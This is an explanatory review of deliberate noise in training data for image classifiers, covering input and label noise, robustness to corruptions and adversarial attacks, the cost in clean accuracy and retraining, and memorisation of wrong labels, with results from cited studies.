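# Deliberate noise in training data: what it does for robustness and what it costs in accuracy and retraining

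## What is added, where, and how harm is measured

Developers who use deliberate noise corrupt part of their own training data before or during training. Some techniques add random disturbance to the inputs, such as grain on a photograph, while others replace correct labels with wrong ones. The aim is usually robustness, meaning that the model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs or training data are worse than expected. These techniques can reduce accuracy on ordinary data, and some need a lot of extra computation.

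In supervised learning, the training set consists of pairs of an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and a label, in this case the digit itself. A neural network turns each input into a probability for every class, and a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the label, so a confident wrong answer produces a high loss. At each training step, the software takes a batch of pairs, computes the gradient, which shows how to change each of the network's internal weights to lower the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

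Training usually runs for many epochs. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, for 200 epochs in batches of 256, or about 47,000 gradient steps. Every image, including any with a wrong label, appeared 200 times with the same label.

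### Where the noise goes

Noise added to an input doesn't change its label. A grainy image of a 7 is still labelled 7, and the network has to recognise the digit from a degraded image. When the noise is in the label instead, the image is unchanged but the gradient pushes the network towards a wrong class.

Label noise means incorrect training labels, whether they arise by accident, attack or design. The noise rate is the share of labels that the noise replaces, or the probability that it replaces any one label. Under symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely to replace the correct one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts this with class-conditional noise, where the chance of an error depends on the true class, and instance-dependent noise, where it also depends on the individual example. Under class-conditional noise, a handwritten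 4 might be mislabelled as a 9 more often than as a 0. Under instance-dependent noise, a smudged 4 is also more likely to be mislabelled than a neat one. Accidental errors tend to be instance-dependent. A developer who injects noise can choose the type, and symmetric noise is the easiest to generate and analyse.

Published noise rates follow two conventions, which are easy to confuse. Some researchers draw the replacement label only from the other classes, while others draw it from all classes, so that it is sometimes the correct label. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give the conversion. If a draw over all C classes replaces a label with probability q, the actual noise rate is q(C − 1)/C. With ten classes, randomising 40% of the labels makes 36% of all labels wrong, and randomising every label makes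 90% wrong.

When noise is drawn matters as well as how much is added. Fixed noise is drawn once before training, so the network sees the same corrupted examples throughout, while fresh noise is drawn again at every step or epoch. With ten classes, a label noise rate of 0.4 and 90 epochs, fixed noise gives four in ten images the same wrong label in every epoch. If the noise is redrawn each epoch, the average image has its correct label in 54 epochs and each of the nine wrong labels in 4.

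Random noise also differs from noise that an attacker selects. Data poisoning is an attack that alters training data to change the trained model's behaviour. If the attacker changes only labels, it is called a label-flipping attack. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoned data that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Even a low noise rate can do harm when an attacker chooses the errors. The largest digit class in MNIST has 6,742 training images, by Baygorrea and Gomes's count. Relabelling 3,400 of them as one other digit changes less than 6% of the training set, but makes the wrong label more common than the right one within that class. If the same number of errors were scattered at random across the training set, the correct label would remain by far the most common in every class.

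### Robust against what

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the threat. If the threat is wrong labels in the training data, the model should be about as accurate as one trained on correct labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a strict version of this requirement, called noise tolerance. A classifier trained by minimising the loss on noisy data must have the same probability of error on clean data as one trained by minimising the same loss on clean data.

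Natural corruption, such as blur, snow or heavy image compression, affects the inputs a model receives in use, even if its training data is perfect. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet photographs. Adversarial inputs are harsher because an attacker searches for a small change, tailored to the model, that produces a wrong answer. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data before training ends, and the test inputs may look entirely normal.

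A network that is robust to one of these threats is not reliably robust to the others. Networks can withstand random noise and still fail under adversarial attack, according to earlier proofs cited in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that more robustness to adversarial changes does not imply more robustness to common corruptions either. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that, in a simple statistical setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different types of adversarial change. When they trained MNIST networks against three types of attack at once, the networks kept only 50% accuracy under attack. This was partly due to gradient masking, in which the network's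 gradients stop pointing towards successful attacks, so the attacks used in training become too weak for the network to learn much from them.

According to several empirical studies summarized in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), models hardened against certain adversarial attacks at test time may become more vulnerable to backdoors planted during training. This is a problem because, as *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) points out, defenders usually do not know in advance which kind of corruption they will face, and a model built for one kind may do badly under another.

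Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made networks substantially more stable under common disturbances such as small shifts in brightness. Gains do sometimes transfer, but researchers have to measure the transfer rather than assume it.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. The most obvious harm deliberate noise can do is to lower it, and the fair comparison is with the same network trained on the same schedule without the noise.

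Accuracy on altered inputs can be measured as an average or as a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a model is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change. In practice, adversarial robustness is measured as robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated size limit. The size of a change is measured with a norm. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm caps the change to any single pixel value, a limit on the ℓ2 norm caps the straight-line length of the whole change, and a limit on the ℓ1 norm caps the sum of the absolute changes. A robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless without the attack, the norm and the limit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives an example of careful testing, using clean inputs, four attacks under each of the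 three norms, and 11 common corruptions.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error on adversarial inputs into natural error, which the model makes even without an attack, and boundary error, which comes from inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. If a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attacker can push a further 35% of the test inputs over a boundary, its robust accuracy is 90% − 35% = 55%. A method can raise robust accuracy by moving boundaries away from the data, but any additional errors on clean inputs may outweigh the gain.

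Robust accuracy depends on the quality of the attack used to measure it. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new defences often succumb quickly to new attacks, so measured robust accuracy tends to be too high. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction. One way to get such a guarantee is to take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Certified accuracy is a cautious measure because inputs without a certificate may also be safe. For the same model and size limit, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

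### Why random wrong labels need not change the best prediction

In principle, if label noise is symmetric, training on the wrong labels does not have to teach a model wrong answers, and a short calculation shows why.

Let there be C classes and symmetric noise at rate e. Some images are ambiguous, so suppose that a given image belongs to a certain class with probability p. After the noise, that class can appear as the label in two ways. It may be the correct label, which the noise leaves alone, with probability p(1 − e). Or another class may be correct and the noise happens to pick this one as the replacement, with probability (1 − p)e/(C − 1). The sum is

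p(1 − eC/(C − 1)) + e/(C − 1).

The noise therefore multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant. As long as the factor is positive, the most likely class stays the same. With C = 10 and e = 0.4, the factor is about 0.56 and the constant about 0.04. If an image is a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1, the noise lowers the 0.9 to about 0.54 and leaves the 0.1 at 0.10. The best guess is still 4, but its margin over 9 shrinks from 0.80 to 0.44. Other noise rates give the following values.

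| Noise rate e | 0.9 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

The factor stays positive while e is below (C − 1)/C, which is 0.9 for ten classes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that below this limit certain networks reach the lowest attainable error as the training set grows, without any countermeasure. At the limit, the labels hold no information. Above it, the correct class becomes the least likely label. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a wrong one, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because their network had in effect learned which digit each image was not. When they drew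 every label at random from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%.

This argument depends heavily on the noise being symmetric, meaning that every wrong label is equally likely. If each wrong label can only be the next class along, so that a mislabelled 3 always becomes a 4, the wrong label overtakes the right one at a noise rate of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Unequal noise rates are harmful even with two classes. In a two-class result that Priebe and colleagues build on, rates of 0.1 for one class and 0.3 for the other weaken the guarantee to twice the lowest attainable error.

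Real training sets are also finite. The number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them, so when the margin falls from 0.80 to 0.44, the training set needs more than three times as many examples. At a noise rate of 0.8, it needs about eighty times as many.

Memorisation is a larger problem. The proof concerns a network whose output approaches the true frequencies of the noisy labels, 0.54 and 0.10 in the example. A big network can instead assign a probability near 1 to whatever label each training image carries. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network on entirely random labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network fitted 100% of the random labels and scored 9.78% on the test set.

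Experiments on symmetric label noise appear to contradict each other, probably in part because training length differs. Priebe and colleagues trained image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported that accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate neared the limit. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, and accuracy fell from 93.5% with clean labels to 69.7% at a noise rate of 0.4 and 32.6% at 0.8. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs at a noise rate of 0.4, test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and had dropped to 65.9% by epoch 200. Reports of clean accuracy under fixed label noise therefore need to state the epoch, because results from the best epoch will show much less harm than results from the last.

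### Counting the cost

Hours of computing time are hard to compare across studies. Baygorrea and Gomes could do 89 full runs in their main experiment because each took less than two minutes on a single graphics card, whereas for a large model even a second run may be infeasible. Three other units are easier to compare.

The first measure of retraining is the number of times the developer must train a model from start to finish. Adding noise to a single run leaves the count at one, but tuning runs count too. Lemire Paquin and colleagues considered five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, for each of their two new adjustable losses, five values of its parameter. Trying every combination would take 25 runs per loss before the final ones. Noise rates need similar tuning, and a method that trains a separate model on each of many noisy copies of the data multiplies the count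 again.

Extra work per run is the computation added to one training run, expressed as a multiple of ordinary training. Drawing random grain or a random label adds almost no computation. Searching for an adversarial change adds much more, because each search step needs its own gradient. With ten search steps per batch, training takes about eleven times the usual number of gradient computations. Noise can also lengthen the run by slowing learning, although training time rose only by a small constant factor in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

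Votes per prediction is the number of model runs needed to produce one answer, whether from one model or several. An ordinary classifier needs one run, while a method that takes a majority vote over 1,000 noisy copies of the input needs 1,000, which the operator must repeat for every query.

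## Noise added to training images

Mathematically, training on noisy images works like a penalty on how sharply the model's output changes with its input. For a linear model the two are exactly equivalent, but even then the model performs worse on clean data.

### The linear case

Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, and training minimises the squared error against a target y. Now add independent Gaussian noise ε to every pixel, with mean zero and variance s². Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

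E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The cross term, 2(w·x − y)(w·ε), vanishes because the noise averages zero, and the remaining term is the variance of w·ε. Minimising this sum is ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty on large weights to ordinary least squares. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) gives the matrix version. With T training examples in a matrix X, noise replaces XXᵀ in the least-squares solution by XXᵀ + T·s²·I, where I is the identity matrix. A network with several layers but no nonlinearity behaves in the same way, because its layers multiply out to a single matrix. As *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) explains, the noise then adds a term proportional to the squared norm of that matrix.

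An example with two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value shows why this helps. Putting a weight of 1 on one pixel gives the same predictions on clean images as putting a weight of 0.5 on each, but the penalty is s² for the first solution and 0.5s² for the second. Training with noise therefore favours the second, which is less affected if one pixel is wrong.

The loss of accuracy is also easy to compute. If the true relation is y = 2x and the single input has a mean square of 1, the best weight without noise is 2. With s² = 0.25 it is 2/1.25 = 1.6, which is too small for clean inputs and gives a mean squared error of 0.16 on them instead of zero. Shrinking the weights can still improve clean test accuracy when training data is scarce, because an unpenalised model also fits random variation in its sample.

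### From linear models to networks

A network's output f(x) isn't linear in the pixels, but for small noise a second-order expansion gives

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + s²‖∇f(x)‖² + s²(f(x) − y)·tr H(x).

Here ∇f contains the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and tr H, a measure of curvature, is the sum of the corresponding second derivatives. A linear model's slopes are its weights and its curvature is zero, so the formula reduces to ridge regression.

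The last term is awkward because it has no lower bound. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that it drops out at the minimum. There, the network's output for each input equals the average target for that input, apart from a correction of order s². The errors f(x) − y therefore nearly cancel, even if individual errors are large, and the term contributes only at order s⁴. The remaining term penalises squared slopes, a form of Tikhonov regularisation. Bishop credits the earlier expansion, with both terms, to Webb.

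The approximation drops all terms beyond second order, so it is of little use for heavy noise. Bishop's argument for ignoring curvature also assumes a very large training set and a network flexible enough to fit the average target, and it applies only once training has reached the minimum.

With cross-entropy, Bishop's penalty becomes the squared slope of the output probability p, divided by p(1 − p). For the usual logistic output, this equals p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the raw score from which the network computes p. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so the penalty for a given slope in the score is largest near the decision boundary.

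Developers can also inject Gaussian noise into every layer of a network. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives a penalty that explains most of the noise's effect. The penalty discourages functions that vary rapidly with the input and leads to wider margins between classes.

### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

If noise shrinks a model's responses too far for clean data, one remedy is to return to clean data regularly. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternate between several epochs on clean images and one in which every image is noisy. In their main experiments, one epoch in five was noisy. They argue that gradually removing the noise loses its regularising effect late in training, and that switching only once between noisy and clean data lets the network forget what it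 learned before the switch.

Switching abruptly causes a problem. Late in training the gradients on clean images are small, and a noisy epoch makes them jump. Wiemann and colleagues therefore rescale each noisy update by

f × (gradient norm in the last clean epoch) / (current noisy gradient norm),

with f = 0.4 in the main experiments. If the clean norm averaged 0.5 and the noisy norm is 4, the factor is 0.4 × 0.5/4 = 0.05. The noisy gradient still sets the direction of the step, but its effective length is 40% of a typical clean one.

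Gaussian noise and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise affect the loss differently. Impulse noise turns each pixel pure black or pure white with probability q. Gaussian noise is as likely to brighten a pixel as to darken it, so its first-order effect averages out, leaving only a curvature penalty of ½s² times the summed second derivatives of the loss, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This agrees with Bishop's slope penalty, because the curvature of the loss includes the squared slopes of the network's output.

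Impulse noise, on average, lightens dark pixels and darkens light ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a replaced pixel averages ½, so if each pixel is replaced with probability q, the expected change in a pixel of value x is q(½ − x). The expected loss therefore includes a first-order term, q(½ − x)·∇L, where ∇L holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. Wiemann and colleagues call this Jacobian regularisation, after the matrix of a function's first derivatives. It acts most strongly on black and white pixels and not at all on mid-grey ones. There is also a curvature term, which gives black and white pixels twice the weight of mid-grey ones.

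The Jacobian label is somewhat inaccurate. Training can push the first-order term below zero, whereas a true penalty on slopes is smallest when the slopes are zero. Wiemann and colleagues connect the two only through an upper bound. They also drop the terms that link pairs of pixels because these scale with q² instead of q. At their highest noise level, q = 0.65, q² is 0.42, which is not negligible. They argue that these terms average out over large batches, but this is not obvious because neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together.

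The researchers trained a WideResNet (a convolutional network) from scratch for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained ImageNet models: the convolutional ResNet50 for 50 epochs, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, for 30 epochs. They tested on corrupted images from CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. For out-of-distribution images (kinds absent from training), they used ImageNet-R, which contains altered renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

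| Model and noise | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, noise types excluded | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, none | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 | – |
| WideResNet, Gaussian | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 | – |
| WideResNet, impulse | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 | – |
| ResNet50, none | 25.8 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet50, Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50, impulse | 25.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 61.8 |
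| ViT, none | 20.1 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| ViT, impulse | 20.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 54.7 |

Every noisy run beats its baseline on every measure. The gains on corrupted images are well outside the margin of error, but the gains on clean images are less certain. The clean gains on CIFAR-100 and the ViT's clean gain with Gaussian noise are smaller than twice their combined standard errors, while the ResNet50's clean gain with impulse noise is clear. The ResNet50's corruption figures need some caution because its baseline error rises from 25.8% on clean images to 82.6% at the mildest of the five corruption levels, which suggests that baseline is unusually fragile.

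Wiemann and colleagues also combined the noise with other training methods, and some results got worse. With Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, Gaussian noise raised the ResNet50's error on ImageNet-R from 61.6% to 62.5%, and impulse noise raised the ViT's clean error from 19.9% to 20.3%. They conclude that convolutional networks do better with impulse noise and transformers with Gaussian noise. The ImageNet results mostly fit this, but the WideResNet, which is convolutional, gained more corruption robustness from Gaussian noise.

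The claim that the method adds almost no computation is fair for a single run. A noisy epoch replaces a clean one, so there are no extra gradient computations, and the only new work is tracking the gradient norms. Choosing the settings takes more computation. A developer who doesn't know which noise suits the model needs a second run to find out, and may also have to tune the noise strength, its frequency and the gradient scaling f. Wiemann and colleagues tried 11 settings of f for each noise type, although they report that values between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar results.

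### One noisy image in ten

A developer can also mix noisy and clean images within the same epoch. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) studied how many noisy images are needed to improve robustness. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur, each at three strengths, and repeated every setting ten times.

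Most of the benefit came from making the first 10% of the training images noisy. When salt-and-pepper noise hit 20% of the pixels in every test image, a network trained only on clean images scored about 25%. With 10 to 20% noisy training images, accuracy rose to about 91%. Under the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to more than 80%, and under the milder blurs it reached about 90%. Ten per cent of the training set is 4,500 images, and the network trains on each of them 100 times.

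Accuracy on clean images stayed around 92% with the mildest salt-and-pepper noise and fell to about 91% with the strongest, whatever share of the training images was noisy. The mildest blur also left clean accuracy near 92%. With the two stronger blurs, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report that accuracy "drop[s] around 20%" as the share of blurred images grows, which could mean a fall by 20 percentage points or a fall to 20%. Either would be a large loss, so their conclusion that noise has minimal impact on clean performance holds for small shares of noisy images but not for the whole range they tested.

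The corrupted test images always had the same type and strength of corruption as the noisy training images. The increase from 25% to 91% therefore measures robustness only to corruption that a developer knows in advance.

### More noise, and stronger noise

Wiemann and colleagues varied how often noisy epochs occurred in their CIFAR-100 runs. The table again gives error rates in per cent. With one noisy epoch in five, the corruption error rates differ from those in their main results by about one percentage point.

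| Noisy epochs out of 100 | Clean, Gaussian | Corrupted, Gaussian | Clean, impulse | Corrupted, impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 24.9 | 50.4 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 25.3 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 |

Adding noise in up to about one in five training epochs does not reduce accuracy on clean images and may improve it slightly. Beyond that, more epochs with Gaussian noise make the network more robust to corruption but less accurate on clean images. With 50 noisy epochs, its error is 2.6 points higher on clean images than without noise, and 10.3 points lower on corrupted ones. When every epoch is noisy, clean images are unfamiliar to the network because it never sees them in training, and its error on them rises by more than 16 points. With impulse noise in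 every epoch, its error on corrupted images is also higher than without noise.

The size of the noisy updates also trades clean accuracy against robustness to corruption. Without gradient rescaling, Gaussian noise raised clean error to 27.6% but reduced corruption error to 43.1%, lower than with any rescaling. The default of f = 0.4 is roughly the setting that most favours clean accuracy, so developers get "free" noise by deliberately keeping it weak. A developer who cares more about corrupted images would choose a larger f and accept lower clean accuracy.

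The strength of the noise matters as much as how many training images contain it. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected accuracy on clean images, while 0.3 and 0.5 lowered it, especially as more of the training images were noisy. A model trained at 0.5 also did worse on its own noisy test set than the models trained at lower levels did on theirs, but it still beat a model trained only on clean images.

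### Corruptions the network has not seen

How useful noise training is depends on whether the gains transfer to other corruptions. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, which, despite its title, used ordinary blur and noise rather than adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned separate copies of an ImageNet vision transformer on 10,000 images each, with either blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made almost no difference on noisy images, and training on noise made almost no difference on blurred ones.

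Clean accuracy also barely changed, even though Gao and colleagues used only corrupted images for fine-tuning. This is probably because they started from a pre-trained model and trained for at most ten epochs. However, the test sets had only 1,000 images, so a loss of about one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that training on specific corruptions does not generalise to unseen ones. It adds that fine-tuning on corrupted images is insufficient when images are highly degraded.

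Noise training can lower accuracy on other corruptions. According to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), training with Gaussian noise significantly lowers accuracy under severe fog and severe changes of contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also reports losses on fog and contrast, and on the weather and digital corruptions as groups, alongside a very large gain on noise. The slope penalty may explain these losses, because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, and the network has learned to respond weakly to small differences. An average over all corruptions can hide such losses, since three of the 15 in ImageNet-C are types of noise.

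*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reaches a much more favourable conclusion, that well-tuned Gaussian noise generalises to unseen corruptions and, with a ResNet50, beats almost all earlier defences on ImageNet-C. Its method differs from earlier ones in important ways. It starts from a pre-trained network, leaves half of every batch clean to protect accuracy on clean images, and tunes the noise strength over nine candidate values. Geirhos and colleagues, who had found no transfer, used far stronger noise. The 2019 experiments that found only a small improvement added noise to every image and trained a different network from scratch.

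Researchers also disagree about whether to vary the strength of the noise. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) warns that networks memorise a fixed noise level and generalise poorly to other noise, so it draws the level from a range. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, a single fixed level gave the highest accuracy. These findings may be compatible, because the warning is about shifts between kinds of noise, while the accuracy result covers corruptions in general.

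The interleaved results also suggest that the benefit transfers to other corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, Gaussian noise cut the error by 5.1 points with the noise corruptions included and by 3.9 points when Wiemann and colleagues excluded them. In the plain ViT runs, Gaussian noise lowered the error from 70.7% to 67.3% on fog and from 81.8% to 79.3% on contrast. But when they combined impulse noise with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss, the ViT's error rose from 64.8% to 66.0% on fog and from 52.7% to 55.3% on pixelated images.

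Some transfer therefore seems real when the noise is mild and clean images stay in the mix, but it is modest compared with what other augmentation achieves. Noise alone left the corruption error on CIFAR-100-C at 47.5%. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image, brought the WideResNet's error down to 36.9% without any added noise, and interleaving Gaussian noise lowered it to 35.3%. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, report 25.1% error (74.9% accuracy) on the same test set after training with synthetic images and artistic style transfer, though their training set-up was different, so the comparison is only rough.

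### Noise shaped to a known corruption

The linear case is one way to think about transfer. If the noise is correlated across pixels, with covariance matrix C, the penalty s²‖w‖² becomes wᵀCw. This penalizes the model's sensitivity only in directions that the noise covers, and most heavily where the noise is largest. Independent noise affects all directions equally, while blur or rotation changes an image in a few particular directions.

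Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, applied this idea inside a network. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and recorded how a given modification changed the activations (the intermediate values) in its second layer. They computed the covariance matrix of these changes and injected Gaussian noise with that covariance into the layer. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images for ten epochs. For comparison, they injected unstructured noise, which had the same average variance but was independent and equally strong for every activation. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the test modification matched the one used to shape the noise.

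| Test images | Structured noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 30 | 28 |
| Partly covered | 78 | 44 | 46 |
| Brightness | 84 | 44 | 57 |
| Contrast | 49 | 16 | 23 |
| Gaussian noise | 82 | 62 | 59 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 |

Unstructured noise gave little protection against most of these modifications, and it made the network clearly worse at handling changes in brightness. Structured noise helped in every case except elastic distortion. But most of the benefit disappeared when Preble and colleagues shaped the noise to one modification and tested the network on another. Gaussian and impulse noise were largely interchangeable, and noise shaped to snow also helped against changes in brightness, but noise shaped to most other modifications gave little protection against anything else.

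Accuracy on clean images fell significantly as the injected noise grew stronger, and it also fell in a small test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Too much noise could also reduce robustness. Under medium motion blur, quadrupling the noise variance lowered accuracy from 70% to 64%.

Against adversarial attacks, by contrast, stronger noise helped, and noise shaped to one attack also worked against others. At a moderately high attack strength, models trained with structured noise kept 33% accuracy against AutoPGD, an automated gradient-based attack, compared with 4% for unstructured noise and 0% for no noise. Direct adversarial training was more effective. At a lower attack strength, it reached 74% accuracy against PGD, a closely related attack, compared with 57% for structured noise. Structured noise also requires matched pairs of clean and modified images to compute the covariance,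 and a developer who has those pairs could train on the modified images directly.

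## Wrong labels that stay wrong and are memorised

A network usually ends up memorising wrong labels that stay the same throughout training. Unlike memorising a noisy image with a correct label, this teaches the network something false. It also makes the network much easier to attack, even where its accuracy on clean test images holds up. Experiments and a mathematical proof both support this, although the proof explains only part of what the experiments found.

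### Benign overfitting

Large neural networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, often do much better on new data than traditional statistics suggests they should. This is called benign overfitting, a name that Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, trace to a 2020 paper by Bartlett and colleagues.

A classifier can memorise wrong labels and still generalise well because a wrong label need only affect predictions very close to one training example. For example, a classifier could give the right answer everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training images. It would fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but its error on clean test images would be zero because a new image almost never coincides with an old one.

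Strictly, overfitting is benign only if the test error approaches the lowest attainable level as the training set grows, and it is catastrophic if predictions become arbitrarily bad. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) argues that neural networks usually fall between the two, in tempered overfitting, where the error settles above the lowest attainable level by an amount that depends on the noise rate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, overfits in this way. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it misclassifies about 10% of test inputs, even with more training data.

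Networks that memorise wrong labels therefore keep only part of their clean accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with between 10% and 60% of the labels flipped. Validation accuracy peaked partway through training, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, with a sharper drop at higher noise rates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, treats this decline as well established. The overfitting can fairly be called benign at low noise rates, but not in cases like the MNIST runs described earlier, where a network lost 30 points of accuracy by memorising labels at a noise rate of 0.4.

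### Adversarial error rises faster than clean error

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) built a very simple task to isolate the effect of label noise on adversarial error (100% minus robust accuracy). They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of copies of them. They then flipped a share of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. Finally, they attacked the network with PGD, which takes many small gradient steps towards a wrong answer. The attack ran for 400 steps and could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

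In this task the pixel noise determines whether the network can memorise wrong labels. With little noise, all copies of the 0 look nearly identical, and the network can't give one of them a different label from the rest. With more noise, each copy has its own random pattern, which the network can use to pick out the mislabelled ones. *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the paper, covers three levels of pixel noise:

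- At a variance of 0.1, the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and both clean error and adversarial error stayed low.
- At 0.3, both errors were zero as long as the network left the wrong labels unfitted. Once it began to memorise them, adversarial error rose rapidly while clean error remained very low.
- At 0.5, the network fitted every label. Clean error rose, and adversarial error rose even more.

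The wrong labels are present at all three variances, but they do harm only when the network fits them. The middle case is the clearest example of damage that a test on clean images would miss.

Sanyal and colleagues also projected the network's internal representation of each image onto two dimensions. They found that most of the successful adversarial images lay close to mislabelled training images that the network had memorised. For example, an altered 0 that the network now classified as a 1 tended to lie near a training image of a 0 with the label 1.

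The same pattern appears on complete datasets. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a chosen share of the MNIST training images and trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for 60 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they used three standard image networks, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. In every network, adversarial error rose sharply as the noise rate increased, while clean error grew much more slowly.

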